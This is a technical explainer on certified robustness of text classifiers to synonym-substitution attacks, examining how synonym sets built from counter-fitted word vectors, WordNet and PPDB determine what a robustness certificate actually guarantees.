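# How the choice of synonym set determines what a text robustness certificate promises

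## What a certificate against synonym swaps states

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a few classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier labels a given text correctly and keeps doing so when someone replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. Researchers began looking for such proofs because ordinary classifiers are brittle. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained on reviews from the film site IMDB. The network correctly rated a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

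A certificate against synonym swaps guarantees that no swap on a given list will change the model's prediction. It doesn't cover swaps outside the list, so the choice of list determines what the certificate promises.

### The space of rewrites

Let x be a text made of the words x₁, …, x_L, with correct label y, and let f be the classifier. Each position i has a substitution set S(x,i), which contains the original word and the words that may replace it. People usually fill these sets from word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), a dictionary or a paraphrase database. The set can depend on the surrounding text as well as the word itself. For instance, Jia and colleagues drop a candidate when the swap makes the text much less likely under a language model, a program that scores how probable a text is.

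Picking one word from each set gives a rewritten text. All the texts that someone can make this way form the perturbation space, which is the product of the substitution sets:

B(x) = S(x,1) × S(x,2) × … × S(x,L)

Suppose the review is "a nice concept fails loudly", and the list offers "good" and "pleasant" for "nice", "idea" for "concept", "aloud" for "loudly", and nothing for the other two words. Each word's set also includes the word itself, so B(x) holds 1 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 12 texts. Real reviews are longer, and the number of texts grows rapidly with length. Jia and colleagues put the median number of possible rewrites for an IMDB review at 10³¹ and the maximum at 10²⁷¹.

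The product form depends on using the original text to fix all the synonym sets in advance. Jia and colleagues started from an attack that swapped one word at a time and looked up new neighbours after each step. One swap could then allow or block others, and a word could drift from its original meaning through a chain of near-synonyms. They ruled out repeated swaps at the same position, which gave them a space they could write down.

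Some certificates also have a swap budget. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) call it R and admit a rewrite only if it differs from the original at R positions or fewer. With R = 1, the invented example shrinks from 12 texts to 5. With R = L, the case Ye and colleagues mainly study, the budget excludes nothing. Jia and colleagues have no budget. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) use small budgets on single sentences from film reviews. Their largest space held 49 texts with a budget of one swap and 5,136 with a budget of three. Two certificates "against synonym substitution" may therefore cover a few dozen texts in one case and 10³¹ in the other.

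### The statement and its proof

A certificate for x is a proof of one sentence:

f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x)

Since x is in B(x), the certificate also states that the classifier labels the original text correctly. The formula has hardly changed since 2019. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses the same form, as do Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) in *S-GBT*, who prove it by bounding the network's first and second derivatives.

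The formula contains a classifier, a label and a set of strings, but nothing that requires the swapped words to be synonyms. If the synonym list paired "nice" with "dreadful", the same arithmetic would determine whether the proof succeeds.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. Robust accuracy, the quantity people want to know, is the share of inputs for which the "for every" sentence is true, whether or not anyone has proved it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy because a proof method can fail on a true sentence but (leaving aside the statistical methods below) cannot succeed on a false one. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack searches B(x) for a text that the classifier gets wrong and may miss one that exists.

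The two bounds can be close together or very far apart. Jia and colleagues found both cases on 1,000 IMDB reviews when they trained the same kind of network in two ways.

When the network was trained specifically to be certifiable, its certified accuracy was 74.2% and its accuracy under attack was 75.0%, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures. When it was trained on extra copies of the reviews with random swaps, its certified accuracy was 0.3% and its accuracy under attack was 35.2%, so its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere in that range. A low certified accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fragile.

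Accuracy measured under attack can also overstate robustness, especially when the space of possible changes is large. Huang and colleagues compared attacks with exhaustive checks on short sentences. One of their networks, trained on adversarial examples, had 76.8% accuracy under an attack limited to three synonym swaps, and 74.6% when every combination was checked. For up to three typing errors, which allow far more combinations, the figures were 74.9% and 25.8%.

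Most proofs go one of three ways:

- Enumeration runs the classifier on every text in B(x). The answer is exact, but the cost grows exponentially with the swap budget.
- Interval bounds draw a box around the vectors of all the words in each substitution set and carry the boxes through the network layer by layer. If the correct label still wins in the worst case at the output, it wins for every text in B(x); the boxes also contain points that match no text, which is why the method can miss a true statement.
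- Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote of its answers on many random rewrites, and bounds how far the vote can shift inside B(x). Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 rewrites per input and test at the 1% significance level, so the certificate holds at a stated confidence, and for the voting classifier only.

Smoothing draws its random rewrites from a smoothing set, which Ye and colleagues distinguish from the substitution set that the certificate covers. The certified text can also differ from the original input, as in *CluCERT* (2025), a smoothing method for large language models that filters out the less informative words before computing its guarantee.

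### The space someone wanted

Let V(x) be the set of all rewrites of x that a reader would accept as equivalent to it. People want a certificate because they care about V, but the proof is about B, and the link between the two is an assumption. Jia and colleagues choose their sets so that a rewrite is likely to be grammatical and to keep its label, and Ye and colleagues expect every rewrite in the space to mean the same to human readers, but neither proof establishes this.

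B and V can differ in two ways. Texts in B but not in V are invalid swaps, which the certificate covers even though no reader would accept them. Texts in V but not in B are paraphrases that the certificate leaves out. For the invented review line, B includes "a nice concept fails aloud", which is unnatural English, and omits "a nice concept flops noisily", which is a natural paraphrase.

The "aloud" swap comes from work by Huang and colleagues, who built their synonym list from a paraphrase database. The list allowed "fails loudly" in a film review to become "fails aloud", and their exhaustive check found that this swap changed the prediction from negative to positive. The review therefore counted against the classifier's robustness, even though hardly anybody would write the altered version. Invalid swaps like this can prevent a classifier from getting certificates it arguably deserved.

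Worse, a certificate can guarantee a wrong label, because it still requires the original label when a swap changes the correct one. The clearest demonstration comes from images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% against any change of at most 0.4 per pixel. They then altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were sound, but they guaranteed the original labels on images where those labels were now wrong.

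A better measure of similarity may not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance which always ranks same-label inputs closer than different-label ones is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would classify perfectly. Their result concerns distances, but synonym lists seem to face much the same difficulty, because a list that allowed exactly the label-preserving rewrites would require the judgement that the classifier is supposed to learn.

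A certificate misses some paraphrases because its synonym lists are short, and others because the product form allows only a choice of one word per position, which can never change the word order or length of a text. Huang and colleagues place paraphrase attacks beyond their specification, and Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) object to the notion of robustness carried over from images because it covers a narrow range of linguistic phenomena. A certificate also may not hold against an attacker who uses a different synonym list. Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, an assumption they call often unrealistic.

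In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe two similar problems with certificates for regions in a space of sentence vectors. A region can contain very few real sentences, or sentences of the wrong class. Their example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If the rephrasing falls inside a certified region, the proof guarantees the wrong class for it.

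### Equivalent in what respect

Which texts belong to V, the set of valid rewrites, depends on what a rewrite must preserve. The usual standards are the label, the meaning and the grammar. "A nice concept fails aloud" still reads as a negative remark, so it is valid by the label standard, but it is doubtful at best by the other two.

The standards cannot be ranked by strictness either. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Their example "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" breaks the grammar but keeps the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, accordingly use "validity" only for keeping the class label and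 measure grammar and meaning separately.

Of the three, only the label is essential to the formula, because proving f(x′) = y is only useful if y is the right answer for x′. Whether a swap preserves the label depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence entails another, though the same change would rarely turn a positive review negative. Meaning and grammar help determine which texts are worth defending against. A spammer may not need clean grammar, but Morris and colleagues observe that someone disguising a plagiarised paper does.

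### When one certificate implies another

Suppose two synonym lists give the spaces B₁(x) and B₂(x) for the same text, and B₁(x) is a subset of B₂(x). A certificate for B₂(x) is then also a certificate for B₁(x), because it covers every rewrite in B₂(x). Huang and colleagues rely on this when they verify a larger, more tractable region that contains the exact set of rewrites. B₁(x) is a subset of B₂(x) whenever each substitution set in the first list is a subset of its counterpart in the second and the first budget is no larger.

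Deleting invalid swaps from a list shrinks the space, so existing certificates remain valid, but adding a missing synonym enlarges it and requires a new proof. This rule assumes that the classifier stays the same. In randomized smoothing, rebuilding the smoothing set from the new list also changes the voting classifier.

Most pairs of synonym lists overlap without either containing the other. If a second list for the invented line has "noisily" in place of "aloud", a classifier may be right on every text in one space and wrong on some text in the other. Neither certificate implies the other, so a certified accuracy of 80% under one list is not a stronger result than 70% under the other. A larger space does not guarantee a stronger certificate, since a space of 10³¹ texts can still lack a rewrite that a space of 12 contains.

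Budgets cause the same problem. The rewrites allowed by a long synonym list with a budget of two swaps and those allowed by a short list with no limit on swaps usually overlap without either set containing the other. *Text-CRS* (2023) instead arranges each word's synonyms by similarity and certifies all changes up to a total radius. One swap to a distant synonym can fall outside that radius while several swaps to close synonyms stay inside it. A budget of one swap would allow the first rewrite and exclude the second.

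## Building a synonym set from counter-fitted word vectors

The simplest way to fill a word's substitution set is to choose the words whose vectors are nearest to its own. This works poorly with ordinary word vectors, because a word's nearest neighbours often include its opposites.

Word vectors can be similar for words with opposite meanings because the training program reads a large body of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "Expensive" shares most of its contexts with "inexpensive" as well as with "costly", since all three can describe a restaurant, a car or a holiday. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used collection of vectors: "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". For "east", the list starts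 with "west". A certificate that used such a list as its synonym set would guarantee that the label stays the same when "an expensive hotel" is changed to "an inexpensive hotel".

Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting while working on dialogue systems, which have to distinguish a user who wants a cheap restaurant from one who wants an expensive one. Counter-fitting adjusts trained word vectors so that listed synonyms move together and listed antonyms move apart. Researchers working on text attacks and certificates later used the adjusted vectors.

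### The counter-fitting objective

Let v be a word's original vector and v′ its adjusted one. The distance between two vectors is d = 1 − cos, where cos is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Write [z]₊ for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. Counter-fitting minimises the sum of three penalties:

- **Repel antonyms:** [1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′ᵥᵥ)]₊, summed over the listed antonym pairs (u, w). A pair costs nothing once its vectors are perpendicular or further apart.
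- **Attract synonyms:** d(v′ᵤ, v′ᵥᵥ), summed over the listed synonym pairs. The pull ends only when the two vectors point the same way.
- **Preserve the neighbourhood:** [d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)]₊, summed over every word i and the words j that originally lay within 0.2 of it. Old neighbours cost something if they drift apart and nothing if they move closer.

Mrkšić and colleagues weight the three penalties equally. The whole adjustment takes under two minutes on a laptop.

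The third penalty spreads the effect of the lists to words outside them, because when the vector for "costly" moves, the vectors that started near it tend to move too. Of eight bad similarity judgements that counter-fitting repaired, five involved pairs that neither list contained. But if two opposites started out close together and aren't listed as antonyms, the same penalty keeps them close, which preserves the mistake.

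The result therefore depends heavily on the lists of antonym and synonym pairs. The 12,802 antonym pairs came from WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by hand, and from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a large collection of paraphrase pairs extracted automatically from translated texts. The 31,828 synonym pairs came from PPDB alone. Those synonym pairs can include at most 63,656 different words, so at least 12,771 of the 76,427 words in the vocabulary had no listed synonym, and the real number is probably much higher. The neighbours of those words depend on the original vectors and on any movement passed on from other words.

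The procedure also can't separate a word's senses, because each word has a single vector for all its meanings. "Bad" has the same neighbours whether it describes a film or milk. Mrkšić and colleagues treated two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed.

The adjusted vectors are clearly better, though still far from a thesaurus. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on PPDB. The average human rater reaches 0.78. Counter-fitting the Paragram vectors corrected the false synonyms "sunrise" and "sunset" but left "bride" and "groom", and "breakfast" and "dinner", too close together.

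After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites are gone, but "afford" is a verb, and "overpriced" implies a criticism that "expensive" may not. The neighbours of "British" now include "London" and "BBC". A substitution set is built from a word's few nearest neighbours, and these can still include poor synonyms even when a correlation over hundreds of word pairs has improved a good deal.

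Someone who needs a synonym list for one task can add their own antonym pairs. For their restaurant system, Mrkšić and colleagues declared all the values of a category to be antonyms, which moved "Chinese" and "Indian" apart. The same method should help a certificate when the correct label depends on the difference between words that a general dictionary doesn't list as antonyms.

### Eight neighbours and a language model

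Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, turned the vectors into an attack on text classifiers. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, combines the ones that do the most damage, and changes one more word in each. A single change goes like this:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
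2. Find its 8 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted GloVe vectors, and discard any that lie more than 0.5 away in Euclidean distance.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, score the result with a language model, and keep the 4 best.
4. Of those, insert the one that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

The attack may change at most 20% of the words in a film review. For the other task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the limit is 25%.

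Steps 2 and 3 work on the text as it stands after earlier swaps. *TextAttack* (2020), an open-source library of text attacks, shows this in the settings it prints for its version. The option to compare against the original text is on for the cap on changed words and off for the distance check and the language model.

A set that shifts in this way is enough for an attack, which only needs to find the next substitution, but a certificate has to cover the whole space of sentences that substitutions can reach. Take the invented review line "a nice concept fails loudly", and suppose the language model accepts "pleasant" before "idea" but not before "concept". An attacker can change "concept" to "idea" and then "nice" to "pleasant", but cannot change "nice" first. The space therefore contains "a nice concept", "a nice idea" and "a pleasant idea", but not "a pleasant concept", and no choice of one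 list per position gives exactly those three.

Checking whether a text belongs to such a space requires searching for a sequence of permitted swaps that produces it. Interval bounds can't be applied directly, because they need a fixed set of words at each position. That set could include every word that some sequence of swaps might put there, but the bounds would then cover many texts that no attack can reach, and the proof would fail more often.

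### Fixing the sets to the original sentence

Jia and colleagues kept the 8 neighbours and the distance limit, but worked out every set from the original text before any swap. A word w from the neighbours of xᵢ enters S(x,i) if

log P(window with w) ≥ log P(window as written) − 5

where the window runs six words to either side and P is the language model's probability. If the logarithm is the natural one, a swap may make the passage up to about 148 times less probable and still get in. The language model is a faster one than Alzantot and colleagues used, which is what made the longer window affordable; theirs reached only one word to either side.

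Jia and colleagues describe the earlier filter as a likelihood threshold too, but Alzantot and colleagues describe it as a ranking. The two can admit quite different words. A ranking keeps the best four of eight candidates however poorly they fit, and drops the fifth even when it fits perfectly, whereas a threshold can keep all eight or none.

Using fixed synonym sets can make the altered text less fluent. The filter tests each swap alone, among the original neighbouring words, and nothing tests combinations of swaps. One of the randomly chosen altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print contains the sentence "I could n't wait unless this comes out on DVD", where the reviewer had written "ca n't" and "till". In the same review, the "beautiful" movie becomes "handsome" and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable". In another, "some of the worst writing" becomes "some of the toughest writing",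 which barely reads as criticism. All these swaps were allowed, so a certificate for either review would have had to cover them.

Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers against every neighbour and applied the language-model filter only at test time, so that the classifiers would not become specialised to one language model. A proof over all the neighbours would also cover the smaller, filtered space.

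A word with no counter-fitted vector has only itself in its substitution set, so a classifier that bases its decisions on such words is easier to certify. Jia and colleagues noticed this in their film-review experiments and deleted every word outside the counter-fitted vocabulary before passing the text to the classifier. Their certified classifier therefore ignores those words altogether. The deletion closes only part of the loophole, because a classifier can rely just as safely on words that are in the vocabulary but have no neighbour within the distance limit.

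### Where chains of neighbours lead

Jia and colleagues considered a much simpler defence, which was to give all neighbouring words the same vector. No swap between neighbours could then affect the classifier, so interval bounds would be unnecessary. But if "good" shares a vector with its neighbour, and that neighbour shares it with its own neighbour, every word along the chain must share it. Jia and colleagues counted the words linked in this way and found a lot of them.

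They followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words. One class contained 19,122 of them, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours. The remaining 6,489 words were in small groups, and the simple defence would work as intended only for these.

Nearly half the words in the vocabulary cannot be swapped, so a certificate doesn't cover rewording them. Well over a third belong to a connected network in which directly linked words are supposed to be synonyms, but words at opposite ends can be antonyms. Repeated swaps could move a word across this network, though the language model would block some of the steps.

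If repeated swaps are forbidden, each certificate extends only one link along the chain, but the chain still limits how many texts can have certificates. Suppose a chain of neighbours leads from "good" to "terrible" and every link passes the language model check. Putting each word of the chain into "it was a good film" gives a series of sentences, each one listed swap from the next. If every sentence had a certificate, the classifier would have to give them all the same label, including "it was a good film" and "it was a terrible film". A certificate requires the label to be correct, so at least one of these sentences cannot have one, however good the classifier or the proof method is. A test set may contain few such sentences, so certified accuracy can still be high.

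### A substitution set and a smoothing set

Ye and colleagues treat two words as synonyms if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. To get these vectors, they counter-fit GloVe vectors and then apply "all-but-the-top", which removes components that nearly all word vectors share. They don't limit a word to eight synonyms. They also use no language model, so a word has the same substitution set in every sentence.

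Ye and colleagues draw the random rewrites for their voting classifier from a different and usually larger set, called the smoothing set. For each word, they collect every word that a chain of synonyms connects to it and keep the 100 with the highest cosine similarity to it. If there are fewer than 100, they keep them all.

It may seem odd to use chains after seeing where they lead. The reason is that the proof depends on overlap. Let q be the share of a word's smoothing set that also belongs to the smoothing set of its synonym, taking the synonym with the least overlap. When an attacker swaps the word, the random rewrites come from a slightly different pool, and q limits how much that can matter. If every word may change, the certificate holds when

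(vote share of the correct label) − (vote share of the runner-up) > 2 × (1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L)

If ten words in a review each have q = 0.98, meaning that 98 of the 100 words are shared, and the rest have q = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.37, so a winning margin above that is enough. With 35 such words, the right-hand side exceeds 1, the largest possible margin, so the condition cannot be met.

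Chains help because they connect a word and its synonym to exactly the same group of words. If the group has 100 or fewer words, both smoothing sets contain all of it, so q is 1 and swapping the word for its synonym cannot change the vote. This applies the earlier merging idea safely to small groups. In larger groups, the cut-off at 100 keeps the random rewrites fairly close to the original word.

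The cut-off greatly affects the result. With a cut-off of 1,000 words, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.09% to 67.54%, probably because the random rewrites no longer resembled the originals. At 20 words, that accuracy stayed high, but the smaller overlap lowered certified accuracy to 65.58%, compared with 81.16% at 100 words. The certificate covered the same list of swaps in all these runs.

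A smoothing set can therefore contain words that nobody would call synonyms without extending the certificate to cover them. If "dreadful" belongs to the smoothing set of "nice" but not to its substitution set, some rewrites given to the voting classifier contain "dreadful", but the certificate still doesn't cover an attacker who replaces "nice" with "dreadful".

### What each choice lets in

| | Alzantot and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
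|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | nearest 8 within Euclidean distance 0.5 | nearest 8 within Euclidean distance 0.5 | all with cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Language model | keeps the best 4 | drops a swap that lowers the log-probability by more than 5 | none |
| Worked out from | the current altered text | the original text | the original word |
| Repeated swaps at one position | possible | forbidden | forbidden |
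| Words that may change | 20% of a review | all | all, in the main experiments |

The limit of eight matters only for words with more than eight neighbours inside the distance threshold, where it drops real synonyms along with other words. It also makes the relation one-sided, because a rare word may have a common word among its eight nearest neighbours while the common word has eight closer ones. A certificate then covers replacing the rare word with the common one, but not the reverse. The cosine rule gives a symmetric relation, which Ye and colleagues assume in their setup, but it doesn't limit how many synonyms a word can have.

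A stricter threshold removes poor neighbours but leaves more words with no substitutes. For vectors of length one, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, so Ye and colleagues' rule looks looser. The comparison is rough because their second adjustment moves the vectors again.

The 0.5 limit is ambiguous in TextAttack's *Faster Alzantot Genetic Algorithm*, which implements the recipe by Jia and colleagues. The option that sets it is named "max_mse_dist", which suggests a squared distance, but the comment beside it describes a Euclidean one. A squared distance of 0.5 would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.75 and would admit noticeably more words than a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

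The language-model filter removes swaps that produce bad grammar or odd word choices, such as "afford" in place of "expensive" before a noun. If counter-fitting leaves two antonyms within the threshold, the filter will probably keep the swap, because "a cheap film" is as fluent as "an expensive film". Omitting the filter, as Ye and colleagues do, therefore mainly adds ungrammatical or unidiomatic texts.

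Anyone who tests a certificate with ready-made attack code should also check that the attack searches the same space the certificate covers. The TextAttack version correctly bases the language model check on the original text, but it allows changes to only 20% of the words and excludes stopwords (very common function words). The space that Jia and colleagues certify has no such cap and includes stopwords, as in a printed example that replaces "did" with "am". The attack therefore searches a smaller space, and a classifier may look more accurate under it than it would over the certified space.

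### The recipe in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and Bouri and colleagues still take the 8 nearest words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, and both cite Jia and colleagues for the choice. Both definitions omit the language model. They also place the neighbours "in the GloVe embedding space" without mentioning counter-fitting, although both works mention it when describing one of the attacks they test against. The phrase may well refer to counter-fitted vectors, since both works follow Jia and colleagues. Read literally, it gives a different list, because plain GloVe puts "cheaper" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive" and a distance of 0.5 needn't select the same words in the plain and counter-fitted spaces.

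Bouri and colleagues' headline results use yet other synonym lists. They report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a set of questions from Yahoo, but the matching entry in their results is accuracy under an attack that takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks words down into units of meaning. They also count only the texts that the classifier got right before the attack, which were 63.3% of the total. The 90.7% therefore doesn't measure the share of texts with a proof over the 8-neighbour sets.

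Other recent work abandons the fixed list of neighbours. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) represents a word's synonyms by a ball around its vector and verifies the classifier over the whole ball. The ball's radius replaces the limit, the threshold and the filter, and the guarantee covers any word whose vector falls inside, whether or not it is a synonym. *CluCERT* draws its random rewrites from WordNet and from embedding neighbours, but it uses these synonyms only for smoothing. It states its guarantee as a number of changed words, with no restriction on what replaces them. On paper, the guarantee therefore covers swapping "nice" for "dreadful", provided the number of changes stays within the certified radius.

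## Building a synonym set from WordNet or a paraphrase database

Building a synonym list from word vectors requires deciding how close two words must be to count as synonyms. A dictionary that groups words with the same meaning removes that decision, because its editors have already made the groups. WordNet is the best-known example. The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) is built from translators' work by a program that records two English phrases as paraphrases when they share a translation in another language. Both databases supplied word pairs for counter-fitting, but a substitution set can also be taken directly from either one.

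### Synsets and parts of speech

WordNet groups words that share a sense into synsets. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets, and each synset belongs to one part of speech: noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For example, "play" shares a synset with "drama" as a noun and with "act" as a verb.

A program that ignores the part of speech gets strange results. WordNet has no prepositions, but it lists "in" as an abbreviation, so such a program returns "inch" and "indium" as synonyms for the "in" of "in the film". WordNet also lists words in their base form, so to replace "recommends", the program has to look up "recommend", find a synonym and add the ending to it.

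Even with the right part of speech, the senses remain. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, take a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". The verb here has the sense "express a good opinion of", and its synset is {recommend, commend}. WordNet also gives it the sense "push for something", as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, with the synset {recommend, urge, advocate}. Someone building a substitution set can use either of these:

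- the sense in use: {recommend, commend}
- the union over all senses: {recommend, commend, urge, advocate}

Chiang and Lee accept only "commend" as a valid swap. "I highly urge it" is plainly wrong, but a reader might find "I highly advocate it" no stranger than "I highly commend it". A sense-matched synonym has the right dictionary meaning but may not be a word people would use in that sentence.

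### One sense or all of them

The union of a word's synsets contains the right synset whichever sense the writer meant, so nobody has to judge the sense. A certificate over the union also covers the sense-matched set. But a bad swap such as "I highly urge it" can prevent the review from being certified.

Using one sense requires a word sense disambiguation program, which guesses the sense from the surrounding words. A wrong guess in this example would give {recommend, urge, advocate}, so the certificate would cover two doubtful swaps and omit "commend", and the proof would not reveal the mistake. The union may include unsuitable words, but it doesn't omit any synonym found in the correct synset.

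A compromise would be to keep the synsets of every sense the program rates as plausible. Whatever the rule, the program has to use the original text to choose the senses before any swap, as Jia and colleagues applied their language model to the original text.

Sense-matched sets are also small. Many synsets contain only one word, so that word has no substitutes. A classifier can have high certified accuracy under such a list simply because the certificate has to cover few substitutions.

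Chiang and Lee name two attack methods that use WordNet, PWWS and LexicalAT (both 2019). They criticise current WordNet attacks for ignoring differences between word senses, and found that most swaps in a set of PWWS attacks used a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Researchers still use WordNet for tests that don't involve proofs. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) replaces a random share of the eligible words in each text with WordNet synonyms to imitate someone disguising AI-generated text.

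WordNet plays a smaller part in the certificates described so far. CluCERT uses it only for smoothing, while Jia et al. and Ye et al. use it only through counter-fitting.

### Paraphrases from translations

Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005), in *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, introduced pivoting, the method behind PPDB. Pivoting starts from a large collection of English sentences and their translations, where an alignment program has matched English phrases to foreign ones.

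1. Take an English phrase, such as "under control", and find the foreign phrases that match it. One is the German "unter Kontrolle".
2. Find the other places where those foreign phrases occur.
3. Collect the English phrases that match them there. In one sentence "unter Kontrolle" matches "in check", so "in check" becomes a candidate paraphrase of "under control".

The candidates vary in quality, so Bannard and Callison-Burch rank them by a probability. If e₁ is the original phrase, e₂ the candidate and f a foreign phrase, then

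p(e₂ | e₁) = Σ p(f | e₁) × p(e₂ | f), summed over every f

Here p(f | e₁) is the probability that e₁ translates as f, and p(e₂ | f) is the probability that f translates back as e₂. Both come from counting how often the alignment program matched the phrases.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula can go wrong. Suppose "loudly" is translated into German as "laut" 60% of the time and "lautstark" 40% of the time, and that "laut" is translated back as "aloud" in 15% of cases and "lautstark" in 5%. Then "aloud" scores 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11 as a paraphrase of "loudly". But "laut" is also a preposition meaning "according to". If it is translated back that way in 30% of cases, "according to" scores 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, which is higher than the score for "aloud".

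Summing over foreign phrases also mixes the senses of the English phrase. Bannard and Callison-Burch found "at the workplace" and "operate" among the paraphrases of "at work", each from different German phrases. They put top-ranked paraphrases into real sentences and had two native speakers judge whether each result kept the meaning and was grammatical. With automatic alignments, 48.9% passed. This rose to 57.0% when they allowed only paraphrases that shared the German phrase used in that sentence's translation, which roughly fixes the sense.

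Correcting the alignments by hand helped more, raising the share that passed to 74.9% without any control for sense. Alignment errors therefore seem to have done more harm than mixed senses. With the automatic alignments, using a language model to help choose paraphrases that fitted the sentence raised the share from 48.9% to 55.3%. With the corrected alignments, it lowered the share slightly.

In *PPDB*, Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) applied pivoting to 106 million sentence pairs in 22 foreign languages. They required both phrases in a pair to have the same syntactic category. This should exclude "according to" as a paraphrase of "loudly" but keep "aloud", which is also an adverb. Excluding entries that pair a phrase with itself, the English database has 7.6 million single-word entries, 68.4 million phrasal ones and 93.6 million patterns, such as the one that turns "the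 X of the Y" into "the Y's X".

A word-for-word certificate can use only PPDB's single-word entries, which are less than 5% of the total. The other entries include many of the paraphrases that make PPDB attractive, such as "we must do our utmost" and "we must make every effort". *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back* (2015) gives this pair as an example that would be hard to find in any other resource.

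### Why a shared translation is not enough

Two phrases can share a translation without meaning the same thing. Pavlick, Bos and colleagues (2015) give several reasons in *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*. Translators organise a text differently, so one version may have a general word where the other has a specific one. For example, if an English text refers to "the CIA" and then "the agency", and the translation repeats the name, pivoting pairs "the CIA" with "the agency". Alignment errors and foreign words with several meanings also produce pairs with no connection.

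The paraphrases of "berries" in the first version of PPDB show the last problem. The top candidate was "embayments", and "racks" came third. The likely cause is the French word "baie", which can mean a berry, a bay or an equipment rack.

Pivoting separates opposites better than ordinary word vectors do, because a translator rarely uses the same word for "cheap" and "expensive". Pavlick and colleagues trained a program to sort PPDB pairs by how their meanings are related. The program misclassified 26% of the opposed or mutually exclusive pairs as equivalent when it used only evidence from English text, and 6% when it used only evidence from translations. PPDB still contains some such pairs, including "oppose" and "support", and "minimal" and "significant". Swapping the words in either pair could reverse the correct label of a review.

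### Size tiers, scores and relation labels

PPDB comes in six sizes, from S to XXXL. For the first version, its makers sorted pairs into these sizes by a weighted sum of seven measures, mostly translation probabilities, and set the weights by hand. The smallest size has about 700,000 single-word and phrasal pairs, and the largest has over 77 million. Equivalents are the most common kind of pair in the smallest size, while unrelated pairs are the most common in the largest. Choosing a larger size therefore adds synonyms that a smaller one misses, but also admits more false ones.

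In *PPDB 2.0*, Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues replaced the hand-set sum with a score trained on human ratings. Five people rated each of 26,455 pairs from 1 to 5, and a regression predicted the average rating from 209 features. The new score's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.71, compared with 0.41 for the old score.

Scores matter because most entries in the full database are poor. Pavlick and colleagues also collected ratings for every listed paraphrase of 100 phrases from Wikipedia. Only 16% averaged 3 or more, and 4% averaged 4 or more. The supplement to *PPDB 2.0* gives examples: "gladness" and "joy" at 5, "prepare" and "create" at 4, and "telescope" and "binoculars" at 3. A cut-off at 3 would therefore be too low for most certificates, because it would admit pairs like the last one.

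Even a perfect score of this kind wouldn't guarantee a valid swap in a sentence, because the raters saw each pair without context and were told to consider meaning and ignore grammar. A high score also doesn't mean that two words are equivalent. In version 2.0, the top four paraphrases of "berries" are "strawberries", "raspberries", "blueberries" and "blackberries". They are far better than "embayments", but each one changes the sentence's meaning.

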